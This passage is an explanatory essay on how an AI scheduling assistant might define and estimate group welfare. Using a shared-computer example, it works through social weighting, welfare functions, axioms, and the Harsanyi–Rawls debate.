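# Defining and estimating group welfare for an AI agent with partial information

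## What does it mean for an agent to act on group welfare?

An AI agent acts on group welfare when it chooses between options at least partly by how they affect several individuals, rather than considering only its assigned task. This matters in practice wherever agents share resources with people or other agents. *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) describes AI agents that all call the same outside service. If a few of them keep resending failed requests, they can hit the service's limit and halt the whole system, even though each is only pursuing its own task. To avoid such results, an agent needs a rule that combines many individuals' interests into one score, and some knowledge of what those interests are.

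Suppose a research team of three, Rosa, Tomas and Wen, shares one powerful computer. An AI assistant decides each evening whose calculations run overnight. Rosa set up the assistant and gave it the task of finishing her simulation as soon as possible. Tonight the assistant can choose between three schedules. It can run Rosa's simulation first, which would take the whole night, run it after two short jobs from her colleagues, or run it only after Tomas and Wen have run everything they want.

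A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one individual, who may be a person or an artificial agent. A *welfare function* is a rule that turns a list of individual utilities into one score for the group. Suppose, for illustration, that the three schedules have these utilities on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Schedule | Rosa | Tomas | Wen | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
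| Rosa first | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Short jobs first | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Rosa last | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 8 | 4 |

The last three columns come from three simple welfare functions. All three rely on a substantive assumption about how one person's utility compares with another's, namely that a 6 for Tomas means as much as a 6 for Wen.

The assistant does not have this table, only the queue of submitted jobs, a record of past ones and perhaps a few messages. It cannot see that Wen has a deadline on Thursday, or that Tomas submitted his job on a whim. An agent has *partial information* when it observes only some of what affects the group's welfare and has to estimate the rest.

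According to Pattanaik's *Social Welfare Function*, Abram Bergson introduced the welfare function into economics in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Both pointed out that the function's form depends on value judgements, so anyone who wants to reach a specific conclusion about social welfare must introduce such judgements openly.

The usual notation for group welfare is W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is an outcome described as fully as the problem requires, Uᵢ(x) is individual i's utility in that outcome, and W is the rule that combines the n utilities. In the example, x is a schedule and n is 3.

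### Four decisions for the designer

Before the assistant can compute W, its designer has to decide who belongs to the group, what counts as welfare for each member, how to combine the members' welfare, and how much weight to give the group's welfare relative to the assistant's own task. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls three of these decisions standing (who is included), measurement (how to find out each member's values) and aggregation (how to combine those values). He was writing about AI systems that follow a society's combined ethical views, but the designer of a system that serves people's interests has to make the same three decisions.

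A designer has to make some of these choices before consulting the group. If Rosa lets the team vote on the scheduling rules, she has already decided who votes and how to count the votes. Baum compares the history of suffrage, in which women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers must make these choices at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) still gives a good reason to consult the group, which is that democratic processes can confer legitimacy because people have then endorsed the principles rather than merely received them.

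**Who belongs to the group.** Tomas and Wen plainly belong to the group. It is less clear whether the department next door does, though its network slows down when the computer runs at full load. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. This design counts only the interests of the occupants, who gain from a fast ride, and ignores the people who live with the pollution. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, a large amount across a worldwide fleet. He also asks whether children, future generations, animals and the AI system itself should count. Mumcu and Yilmaz study a setting in which every member of the group is an AI agent.

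Group boundaries also determine what counts as a side effect. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) consider two competing companies. An AI system that helps one win customers benefits that company's workers, shareholders and suppliers but harms the other company. A designer who draws the group around the first company will count only the benefit. But larger groups tend to agree on less, so an agent serving a wider group has fewer settled preferences to go by.

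An individual's welfare could mean satisfied preferences, experienced wellbeing or met needs. By the first definition, Tomas is better off if he gets the schedule he wants. By the second, Wen's welfare depends on things like whether she spends the night worrying. By the third, Rosa's depends on things like whether she has her results in time for a deadline she cannot move. These definitions can give different answers for the same person. Tomas may badly want the computer for a calculation that will be of no use to him, and Wen may sincerely say that she doesn't mind waiting and then miss her deadline. Korinek and Balwit find a similar ambiguity in the instruction to "make us happy", which could refer to pleasant experience or to satisfaction with life as a whole.

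The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that the same formal framework can be applied to subjective utility, resources, opportunities or capabilities (what a person is actually able to do and be), so the mathematics does not determine which to use. The choice still affects what counts as equal treatment. If people's needs differ, equal incomes need not leave them equally well off. Similarly, four hours each on the shared computer may be ample for Tomas and useless to Wen.

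A member's welfare is also different from a member's opinion. Pattanaik imagines someone who argues that a complete ban on smoking in public places is better than a partial one on the grounds that 99% of the population think so. That is a sensible reason if the question is what society should do given people's views, but a strange one if the question is which ban would make people better off. An assistant that lets the team vote on schedules aggregates opinions, usually without taking account of how strongly each person feels. An assistant that works out how each schedule would affect each member makes a welfare judgement, in which it is natural to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The utilities in the table represent members' welfare, not their opinions.

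**How to combine individuals.** Even a designer who knows every utility in the table must still choose how to combine them. The *utilitarian sum*, which adds up everyone's utility, selects "Rosa last", with 24 points. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the highest minimum utility, selects "short jobs first", where nobody falls below 6. The arguments for each rule are ethical, and more data about the team would not settle them. This is the central objection Baum and Slavkovik (2025) raise in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* to designs that settle moral questions by aggregating human preferences. They argue that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, and that building the procedure into a trained model only makes that decision harder to see.

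Any welfare function of this form also leaves out everything except utilities. Suppose Wen had reserved the night a week ago. Most people would think the reservation matters, but it changes W only if it changes someone's utility. In an example Pattanaik takes from John Stuart Mill, a man's religion may annoy his neighbours exactly as much as his loud music in the early hours, yet Mill would have counted only the religion as the man's private business. Utilities alone cannot express that distinction. A designer who cares about promises or rights has to build them in separately, for instance as limits on which schedules the assistant may consider.

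The assistant could just carry out the task Rosa gave it, or it could also consider her colleagues' welfare. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others, and *socially aligned* if its goals take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two coincide when the operator cares about others as much as about herself. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how much of Rosa's goal the assistant should give up for her colleagues' sake.

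### The socially weighted objective

One number can express that decision. The *social weight*, written λ (lambda), is the share of the agent's objective, from 0 to 1, that goes to group welfare instead of the agent's own task score. Mumcu and Yilmaz define the agent's objective as

U = (1 − λ) · (own score) + λ · (average group welfare)

where the average runs over all n members of the group and includes the agent's own score. They use it to analyse a model of congestion on a shared resource, but the formula does not depend on that model. In the example the own score is Rosa's utility, since her simulation is the assistant's task.

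At λ = 0 the second term vanishes, so only Rosa's own utility counts. The schedules "Rosa first", "short jobs first" and "Rosa last" score 10, 9 and 4, and the assistant puts Rosa first. At λ = 1 only the average counts, the scores are 5, 7 and 8, and Rosa goes last. At λ = 0.5 each score is the midpoint between Rosa's utility and the average, which gives 7.5, 8 and 6, so the assistant runs the two short jobs first. Compared with going first, Rosa loses one point of utility and her colleagues gain seven between them. "Rosa first" wins for any λ below 1/3, "short jobs first" between 1/3 and 5/6, and "Rosa last" above 5/6. Small adjustments to λ therefore often have no effect, but one that crosses 1/3 or 5/6 changes the whole night's schedule.

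Even a weight of 0.5 favors Rosa over her colleagues, because her utility enters the formula twice, once as her own score and once in the average. With three people, her utility has a total weight of 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds, while Tomas and Wen have one sixth each, so she counts four times as much as either of them. In a team of twenty with the same λ, she would count twenty-one times as much as any one colleague, because each person's share of the average shrinks as the team grows. Everyone counts equally only at λ = 1, which corresponds to what Korinek and Balwit call perfect altruism.

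Much of this depends on using an average. For a fixed group, the sum and the average always rank schedules in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when the agent weighs welfare against its own score. If the formula used the sum, λ = 0.5 would give Rosa twice the weight of each colleague in a team of any size. A value of λ therefore means little without the size of the group and the scale of the two terms.

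The designer can also replace the average with another welfare function. If that function is the lowest utility in the group, λ = 1 would lead the assistant to run the short jobs first. When an agent's task does not represent any member's interest, as with a nightly backup, the designer has to decide whether to include the task score in the group's average.

### Estimated welfare and its three unknowns

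In practice, the agent has only an estimate of group welfare, although the formula treats it as a known quantity. Mumcu and Yilmaz make this point about systems built on language models, where an individual's score is often not directly observable and an evaluator has to approximate it. In their procedure, the agent generates a few candidate actions and scores each one for its own task and for its predicted effect on the group. It then weights the two scores by λ and chooses the candidate with the highest total. The group score can come from the language model itself, when asked how the action affects each other agent's chances of success. It can also come from a separate model that acts as judge, or from a calculation if the designer knows how the shared resource behaves.

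The assistant therefore maximises (1 − λ) · (own score) + λ · (*estimated* average welfare). Raising λ makes the assistant rely more on the estimate without improving it. At λ = 1 the assistant maximises only its estimate of the team's welfare, which may be wrong. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist whose idea of society's preferences differs from the real ones becomes a dictator.

Three different things can be missing from the agent's picture, and it is easy to confuse them. For Tomas they are:

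- his *utility*: how good or bad each schedule would be for him;
- his *demand*: how many hours on the computer he requests or can use;
- his *next action*: what he will in fact do this evening, such as submit the job, submit a bigger one, or cancel and go home.

A person's utility, demand and actions do not determine one another. Tomas may request ten hours for a calculation that hardly matters to him, while Wen's whole week depends on getting twenty minutes. An assistant that infers utility from demand would then wrongly favour Tomas. He may also reserve the ten hours and never start the job, which wastes them if the assistant kept them free. Or the assistant may correctly predict that Wen will withdraw her request when the queue is long, but wrongly conclude that the delay does her no harm.

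The unknowns reduce to one only in special settings. In the congestion model of Mumcu and Yilmaz, an agent's only action is to choose how much of the resource to demand, and everyone's utility follows from these demands by a formula the designer wrote in advance. An agent with a good estimate of the others' demands can therefore estimate everyone's utility. Rosa's assistant has no such formula. It can see in the queue that Tomas asked for ten hours, but it still has to find out what those hours are worth to him.

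## Should the agent maximise the sum, the minimum or something between?

Suppose Rosa tells the assistant to stop favouring her and to serve the whole team. That sets the social weight λ to 1, but the assistant still needs a welfare function to choose a plan for sharing the computer over the coming year. Assume for now that it knows how good each plan would be for each person, and that these values are comparable between people.

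| Plan | Rosa | Tomas | Wen | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 70 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 126 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

Plan X runs the longest calculations first, which suits Rosa and Tomas but leaves Wen with almost nothing. Plan Z gives everyone equal slots that are too short for anyone's work. Plan Y is a compromise between the two. The agent chooses X if it maximises the sum, Y if it maximises the product and Z if it maximises the minimum.

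### The main welfare functions

Under the utilitarian sum, a point counts the same whoever receives it. If the agent chooses X over Z, Wen loses three points and Rosa and Tomas gain nine between them, so X has the higher sum. By the same arithmetic, a plan with utilities (19, 0, 0) would beat all three plans.

Maximin depends only on the lowest utility, so it ties Z with a fourth plan, (9, 4, 4), although Rosa would gain five points and nobody would lose any. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off are equal, then the third worst-off, and so on, so it ranks (9, 4, 4) above Z. The economist John Harsanyi notes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that the philosopher John Rawls favoured leximin wherever maximin was not specific enough.

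*Nash welfare* multiplies everyone's utility, so proportional changes matter. Doubling Wen's utility from 1 to 2 raises the product as much as doubling Rosa's from 10 to 20. The rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) reports that engineers often use it to share out bandwidth and to time traffic signals. In bargaining, each person's utility is measured from a fallback, meaning what they would get if the talks failed. If Rosa's fallback were 6 and her colleagues' were 0, she would refuse Z, and the products for X and Y would be 4 × 7 × 1 = 28 and 1 × 6 × 3 = 18, so the rule would now choose X. Chen and Hooker point out that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even when the bargaining is rational.

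The *power mean* connects these rules through a single parameter p:

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum if the group is fixed. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), which ranks plans in the same order as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. When p is 0 or below, the formula requires every utility to be positive.

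| p | X | Y | Z | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 4 | X |
| 0.5 | 5.15 | 5.18 | 4 | Y |
| 0 | 4.12 | 5.01 | 4 | Y |
| −1 | 2.41 | 4.67 | 4 | Y |
| −3 | 1.44 | 4.07 | 4 | Y |
| −4 | 1.32 | 3.86 | 4 | Z |

The choice changes from X to Y at about p = 0.52 and from Y to Z at about p = −3.3. Engineers call this family *α-fairness*, where α (alpha) equals 1 − p, so α = 0 gives the sum and α = 1 gives Nash welfare.

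*Rank-weighted sums* are another compromise between the sum and the minimum. The designer sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and assigns them decreasing weights, so the lowest utility counts most. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the plans score 27, 28 and 24, and Y wins. With weights of 10, 2 and 1, they score 34, 49 and 52, and Z wins.

Economists also call these rules generalised Gini functions, after the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. The coefficient is the sum of the gaps in utility between all pairs of people, divided by the number of people times total utility. It is 1/3 for X, 1/6 for Y and 0 for Z. One proposal that Chen and Hooker review multiplies total utility by one minus this coefficient, which gives 12 for X, 13.3 for Y and 12 for Z. For three people, this equals a rank-weighted sum with weights of 5/3, 1 and 1/3.

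A designer may also want to protect the worst-off only up to a point. Hooker and Williams proposed a rule for this in 2012. The designer sets a threshold Δ (delta) in the same units as utility, and anyone within Δ of the lowest utility counts as disadvantaged enough to deserve priority. At Δ = 0 the rule is the sum, and at a large enough Δ it is maximin. One formula that behaves this way is

W = the sum, over all individuals, of max(uᵢ − Δ, lowest utility)

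Everyone within Δ of the worst-off person then counts as if they had only that person's utility. At Δ = 2, plans X, Y and Z score 14, 12 and 12, so X ranks first. At Δ = 4, they score 10, 9 and 12, so Z ranks first. The top plan changes from X to Z at Δ = 3, and the compromise plan, Y, does not rank first at any threshold.

Chen and Hooker like the threshold because a designer can relate it to the problem at hand, which is hard to do with α. But they criticise the rule for ignoring every disadvantaged person except the worst-off. With Δ = 4, for example, plan Y scores 9, and so would a plan that lowered Rosa and Tomas to Wen's level, (3, 3, 3). Their own method replaces the minimum with leximin and maximises a series of functions in sequence. It took from under a second to 18 seconds per threshold on a healthcare problem and a disaster-preparation problem of realistic size.

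### Axioms that separate the rules

An agent that judges each choice by intuition can end up with no best option. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) gives an example with two people and three options, (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). Many people would rank (6, 6) above (5, 9) because it is equal, and (6, 7) above (6, 6) because someone gains and nobody loses. They might then rank (5, 9) above (6, 7), because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. These judgements form a cycle, in which every option ranks below another.

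A welfare function gives each option one score, so its rankings cannot form a circle, but it must conflict with at least one of the three judgements. The sum and the product conflict with the first, and leximin conflicts with the third. To avoid going through every possible case, theorists compare welfare functions by *axioms*, general conditions that a good welfare function should arguably satisfy.

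The *Pareto* axiom requires that a plan score higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Maximin violates this axiom because it scores (4, 4, 4) and (9, 4, 4) equally. It satisfies only a weaker version, in which a plan must score higher if it is better for everybody. Nash welfare satisfies the full axiom as long as all utilities are positive. If one person's utility is zero, the product is zero whatever the other utilities are.

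*Anonymity* requires that swapping people's names not change the score, so (10, 7, 1) is as good as (1, 7, 10). All the rules above satisfy it, but the socially weighted objective does so only at λ = 1. A designer may break anonymity on purpose, for example to favour a disadvantaged group.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe welfare as a weighted average in which a planner chooses how much each person counts, and they stress that equal weights are a value judgement too. They treat even training a model for accuracy as maximising a welfare function, in which everyone has the same weight and each person's utility is 1 if the model's prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is not.

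The *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* applies to transfers of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one that keep the total the same and don't reverse their positions. The strict form requires such a transfer to raise welfare, while the weak form requires only that it not lower welfare. Moving two points from Rosa to Wen turns X into (8, 7, 3), which leaves the sum at 18 and raises the product from 70 to 168. Threshold rules can violate even the weak form. With Δ = 4 in the formula above, moving two points from the first person to the second in (10, 4, 1) lowers the score from 8 to 7.

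*Separability* requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Suppose two plans give Tomas and Wen either (7, 2) or (5, 3), and Rosa's utility is the same under both. With rank weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, the assistant would choose (5, 3) if Rosa has 4, by 22 points to 21. If Rosa has 10, it would choose (7, 2), by 30 to 29. Rosa's utility would therefore change which plan her colleagues get, even though the choice doesn't affect her. The power means avoid this because each person's utility contributes separately to the total.

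| Welfare function | Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Power mean with p below 1, including Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum with falling weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold rule with Δ above 0 | Weak version only | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Weak version only | Weak form only | No |

Someone who accepts all four axioms in their strict forms can still choose any of the three plans. A power mean with p just below 1 selects X, Nash welfare selects Y and leximin selects Z.

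### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

By the 1950s, economists had largely stopped defining welfare as a sum of utilities and adopted Bergson's more general welfare function. Harsanyi begins his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with this change, and he went on to defend the sum. In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) count three arguments, one of which relies on separability. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem instead starts from how people and societies should rank gambles.

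The theorem uses *von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities*. A person's numbers are VNM utilities if she ranks gambles by their expected utility, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if Wen's numbers are VNM utilities, she considers a certain 4 exactly as good as a coin toss between 7 and 1. Such numbers exist whenever a person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which require, among other things, that she rank A above C if she ranks A above B and B above C.

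Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. The first is that each individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory. The second is that the overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are for the group, obeys it too. The third applies the Pareto axiom to gambles. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

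1. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall. Overall goodness can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. A fair coin toss between X and Z gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities in the two plans. The list for the coin toss is (7, 5.5, 2.5).
3. Since the overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, the overall score of the coin toss must lie halfway between the scores of X and Z. The same reasoning applies to any two gambles and any probabilities.
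4. A function that always behaves this way is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.
5. A gain for one person that costs nobody anything must count as an improvement. As Karni and Weymark (2024) note, this strong version of the Pareto condition allows all the weights to be positive.

Trying another rule, such as multiplying people's utilities, shows the force of the argument. If the assistant multiplies expected utilities, the coin toss between X and Z scores 7 × 5.5 × 2.5 = 96.25. X scores 70 and Z scores 64, so the assistant would rank the coin toss above both of the plans it can lead to, which violates expected utility theory. If the assistant instead calculates the product for each result of the toss and takes the average, the coin toss scores 67. The assistant would then rank a guaranteed (6.9, 5.4, 2.4),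 with a product of 89.4, above the coin toss, even though all three people have a higher expected utility with the coin toss. This violates the Pareto condition.

Someone who wants to keep Nash welfare for VNM utilities must therefore give up one of the conditions, and philosophers have found reasons to doubt both. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for a single benefit can be fairer than giving it to one person outright, so the overall ranking should not have to obey expected utility theory. Other critics whom Greaves cites argue that individuals have authority over their tastes but not over the facts. If the whole team supports a gamble only because they misjudge its odds, their agreement is a poor reason to take it.

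The theorem also leaves the weights open, and in the example the best option depends on them. If Rosa and Tomas each have a weight of 1 and Wen has a weight of w, X scores 17 + w, Y scores 13 + 3w and Z scores 8 + 4w. X scores highest if w is below 2, Y if w is between 2 and 5, and Z if w is above 5. Choices between gambles cannot determine w, because multiplying all of Wen's numbers by ten would describe the same choices equally well. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

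Giving Wen a large weight is also different from concern for the worst-off. The weight applies to her however well off she is, so it would still favour her under a plan that made her the best-off member of the team.

Harsanyi has a separate argument for equal weights. He asks how someone would choose between two social systems if they had the same chance, 1/n, of occupying each of the n positions in society. A person who maximises expected utility would choose the system with the higher average utility. In the example, a one-in-three chance of being Rosa, Tomas or Wen is worth 6 under X, 5.33 under Y and 4 under Z. Harsanyi says the equal chances can simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight from the start.

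The argument requires the chooser to imagine having Wen's tastes as well as her slot on the computer. Harsanyi considers this difficult but unavoidable. Someone judging whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory has to consider whether they like fish.

### Do the theorem's numbers measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on the weights. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, but Harsanyi's theorem is about VNM utilities, which represent how people rank gambles. A person's wellbeing and VNM utility put outcomes in the same order, but the sizes of the differences between outcomes may not match.

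Suppose the numbers in the table measure wellbeing, and each person's VNM utility is the square root of their wellbeing. A coin toss between 9 and 1 then has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as a certain 4, so each person considers the two equally good even though the coin toss averages 5. The equally weighted sum of the square roots is 6.81 for X, 6.83 for Y and 6 for Z. All of Harsanyi's conditions hold, but the assistant would choose Y, which has less total wellbeing than X.

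Rawls similarly argued that VNM utilities mainly express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. Harsanyi thought the man does this because the large sum is at least a thousand times as important to him as the small one, so his choice reveals how much he cares about each. This explanation is possible, but it assumes that a taste for risk plays no part in the choice, which is what the critics dispute.

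Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, people could say that one life was going better than another, but words like "wellbeing" had no precise scale on which one improvement was exactly twice another. On her view, Harsanyi used VNM utility to make this vague idea precise and then showed what followed, so he was not confusing VNM utility with some other well-defined quantity. If she is right, the dispute is largely about what "wellbeing" means.

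Scholars still disagree about the significance of Harsanyi's theorems. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the theorems were first welcomed as groundbreaking, but Sen then criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that allows individuals' utilities to vary. He argued that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections, but considered several questions of interpretation unsettled.

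Whether Harsanyi's theorem applies to the assistant's overall score depends on how the utilities are measured. If the designer estimates them from the risks people are willing to take, and accepts Harsanyi's conditions, the score has to be a weighted sum. If the team members rate each plan from 0 to 10, the theorem doesn't justify adding the ratings unless the ratings also predict how people would choose between gambles.

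### Rawls, Harsanyi and the worst-off

The best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971. Rawls asks what principles people would agree on for their society's basic institutions if they did not know their own position, talents or interests. He calls this situation the *original position*, and the lack of knowledge the *veil of ignorance*. Harsanyi's equal-chance argument uses almost the same device, but in Rawls's version people judge each set of institutions by the worst position in it, instead of treating every position as equally likely. They therefore arrive at the *difference principle*, which evaluates institutions by how well off their least advantaged members are.

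Rawls thought that unusual features of the original position justify making decisions this way there, but he did not claim that it is sensible in general. The people in the original position have no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee themselves, and some alternatives have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. Chen and Hooker summarise the argument as a test of what people could accept once they learn who they are. A rational person would not accept being the least advantaged unless every other policy would have left her even worse off. In the example, Wen could object to X because another plan gives her four times as much. Under Z, nobody could object that another plan would have raised the lowest position.

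Harsanyi's main criticism is that maximin leads to absurd choices under uncertainty. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago, which requires a flight. Since the plane might crash, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin selects the New York job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that a person who consistently followed maximin could never cross a street. To compare this with expected utility, suppose the New York job is worth 3, the Chicago job 10 and death −10,000. Chicago then has the higher expected utility as long as the risk of a crash is below 1 in 1,430, and real flights are far safer than that.

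He also denies that people in the original position can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can have either $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election or $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first bet, you are treating a win as at least 50% likely. Similarly, he argues, choosing by maximin means treating it as almost certain that you will end up in the worst position, and nothing justifies such a high probability.

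His other examples concern the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate. Whether it does depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure only the remaining length of life, then whichever patient gets the drug, the other dies immediately, so maximin ranks the two choices equally and leximin favours the healthy patient. Harsanyi's conclusion follows if going without the drug would leave the cancer patient worse off than it would leave the healthy patient.

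Another example avoids this complication. A society can spend a surplus either on advanced education for a person with exceptional mathematical ability or on training for a severely disabled person, who would benefit only slightly. The difference principle favours the training no matter how small its benefit or how great the other person's loss. In the shared computer example, maximin similarly ranks (4, 4, 4) above (100, 100, 3.9). Rawls accepted such consequences because he thought that sacrificing one person's interests for a larger total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they have no prior right to is not the same as using them. He added that, even if it were, ignoring a large need for the sake of a small one would be a worse case of using someone.

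In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which his critics had conflated. He offered reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. This weakens the objection about the flight to Chicago, which concerns one person's choice under risk. He replied to the medical and educational examples that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". It applies to the basic structure of a society and was not meant for deciding which patient a doctor should treat.

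Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A health service that decides whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill faces the doctor's dilemma with hundreds of thousands of people, and he asked at what number the principles of morality are supposed to change. His reply answers a restriction based on the number of people involved, but Rawls also limited the difference principle to the design of institutions and the distribution of goods that any rational person would want, and that limit applies however many people are affected. The restriction makes it harder to justify building maximin into an AI agent. A schedule for three researchers is not a basic institution of society, so Rawls's argument does not give the assistant a reason to choose Z.

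Harsanyi thought that maximin leads to much the same policies as utilitarianism in most situations, and that it can be a useful approximation in areas such as taxation, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons between people.

### Prioritarianism

*Prioritarians* agree with Rawls that it matters more to help people the worse off they are, and with Harsanyi that a small benefit to the worst-off should not outweigh every loss to others. In Greaves's definition, they add up a *concave transform* of each person's wellbeing:

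W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)

Here g always rises, but more and more slowly, so each extra point adds less than the one before. If g is the square root, raising Wen from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score, while raising Rosa from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. If g is the logarithm, the score ranks plans in the same order as Nash welfare. Every power mean with p below 1 ranks plans in the same order as some sum of this kind.

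Giving priority to the worse-off is different from valuing equality. Derek Parfit, who called the first position the Priority View, pointed out that someone who values equality for its own sake has to see something good in making the better-off worse off. Reducing everyone in plan X to Wen's level would give (1, 1, 1), which is perfectly equal and benefits nobody. A prioritarian can say that this is worse in every way. Chen and Hooker similarly note that inequality measures can rate evening out wealth among millionaires as highly as improving the lives of the very poor.

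Rank-weighted sums also favour the worse-off, but they set a person's priority by their rank relative to others, while prioritarianism sets it only by how well off the person is. A prioritarian would therefore consider Wen's claim to an extra hour just as strong if Rosa and Tomas left the team.

Harsanyi's theorem still challenges this view. Suppose a choice affects only Wen, and her VNM utilities accurately measure her wellbeing. She can have a guaranteed 4.5 or a coin toss between 9 and 1. The coin toss is better for her because its expected utility is 5. An assistant that takes the square root of each possible result gets an average of 2 for the coin toss and 2.12 for the guaranteed outcome. It would therefore choose the guaranteed outcome, which is worse for Wen and benefits nobody else. A prioritarian can accept this result for the sake of avoiding very bad outcomes, or can deny that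 VNM utilities measure wellbeing, as Sen and Weymark did.

Prioritarianism also leaves open how strong the priority should be. Chen and Hooker object that α has no clear meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to choose a value. But they show that α implies a rate of exchange between people's utilities, which a designer can examine directly. For small changes, one unit of utility for person i is worth (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for a better-off person j.

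In plan X, where Wen has 1 and Rosa has 10, one unit for Wen is worth about 3 of Rosa's units at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0 and 10,000 at p = −3. Y overtakes X at an exchange rate of about 3 to 1, which many designers might find acceptable. Z overtakes Y only when p falls to about −3.3. At that value, one unit for Wen in plan Y, where she has 3 and Rosa has 7, is worth about 38 of Rosa's. A designer who finds that rate too high should choose Y over Z.

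## What comparisons between people does each welfare function need?

An exchange rate of 38 to 1 between Rosa's utility and Wen's is meaningful only if both numbers are on the same scale, which the example has assumed from the start. This assumption is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one individual's utility level, gain or loss is larger than another's. Different welfare functions need different comparisons, so a designer can choose only among functions whose comparisons they can defend.

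### The arbitrary unit and zero

The unit and zero of a VNM utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Just as 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature, different sets of utilities can represent the same preferences. The designer can multiply Rosa's utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing the choices they predict. Her utilities of 10, 7 and 4 for the three plans could equally be 1, 0.7 and 0.4, or 15, 12 and 9.

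This does no harm while the agent considers only Rosa. Once it combines her numbers with other people's, the unit and zero can decide the outcome. The following changes of scale affect which plan each rule selects, with the winning score in brackets:

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X (18) | Y (126) | Z (4) |
| Multiply Rosa's by 0.1 | Y (9.7) | Y (12.6) | X (1) |
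| Add 5 to Wen's | X (23) | X (420) | X and Y tie (6) |
| Add 5 to everyone's | X (33) | X (1,080) | Z (9) |
| Take the square root of everyone's | Y (6.83) | Y (11.2) | Z (2) |

Multiplying Rosa's utilities by 0.1 makes her gains count a tenth as much in the sum, and it makes her the worst-off person under Y and Z. It doesn't change the ranking by product, because every plan's score falls by the same factor. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls this property of Nash welfare *scale independence* and adds that only the ratios between each person's own utilities affect the ranking.

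Adding 5 to Wen's utilities adds 5 to every plan's sum, so X still has the highest sum. But Nash welfare depends on proportional changes. On the original scale, Wen's utility triples between X and Y, from 1 to 3. On the new scale, it rises by only a third, from 6 to 8, which no longer makes up for her colleagues' losses.

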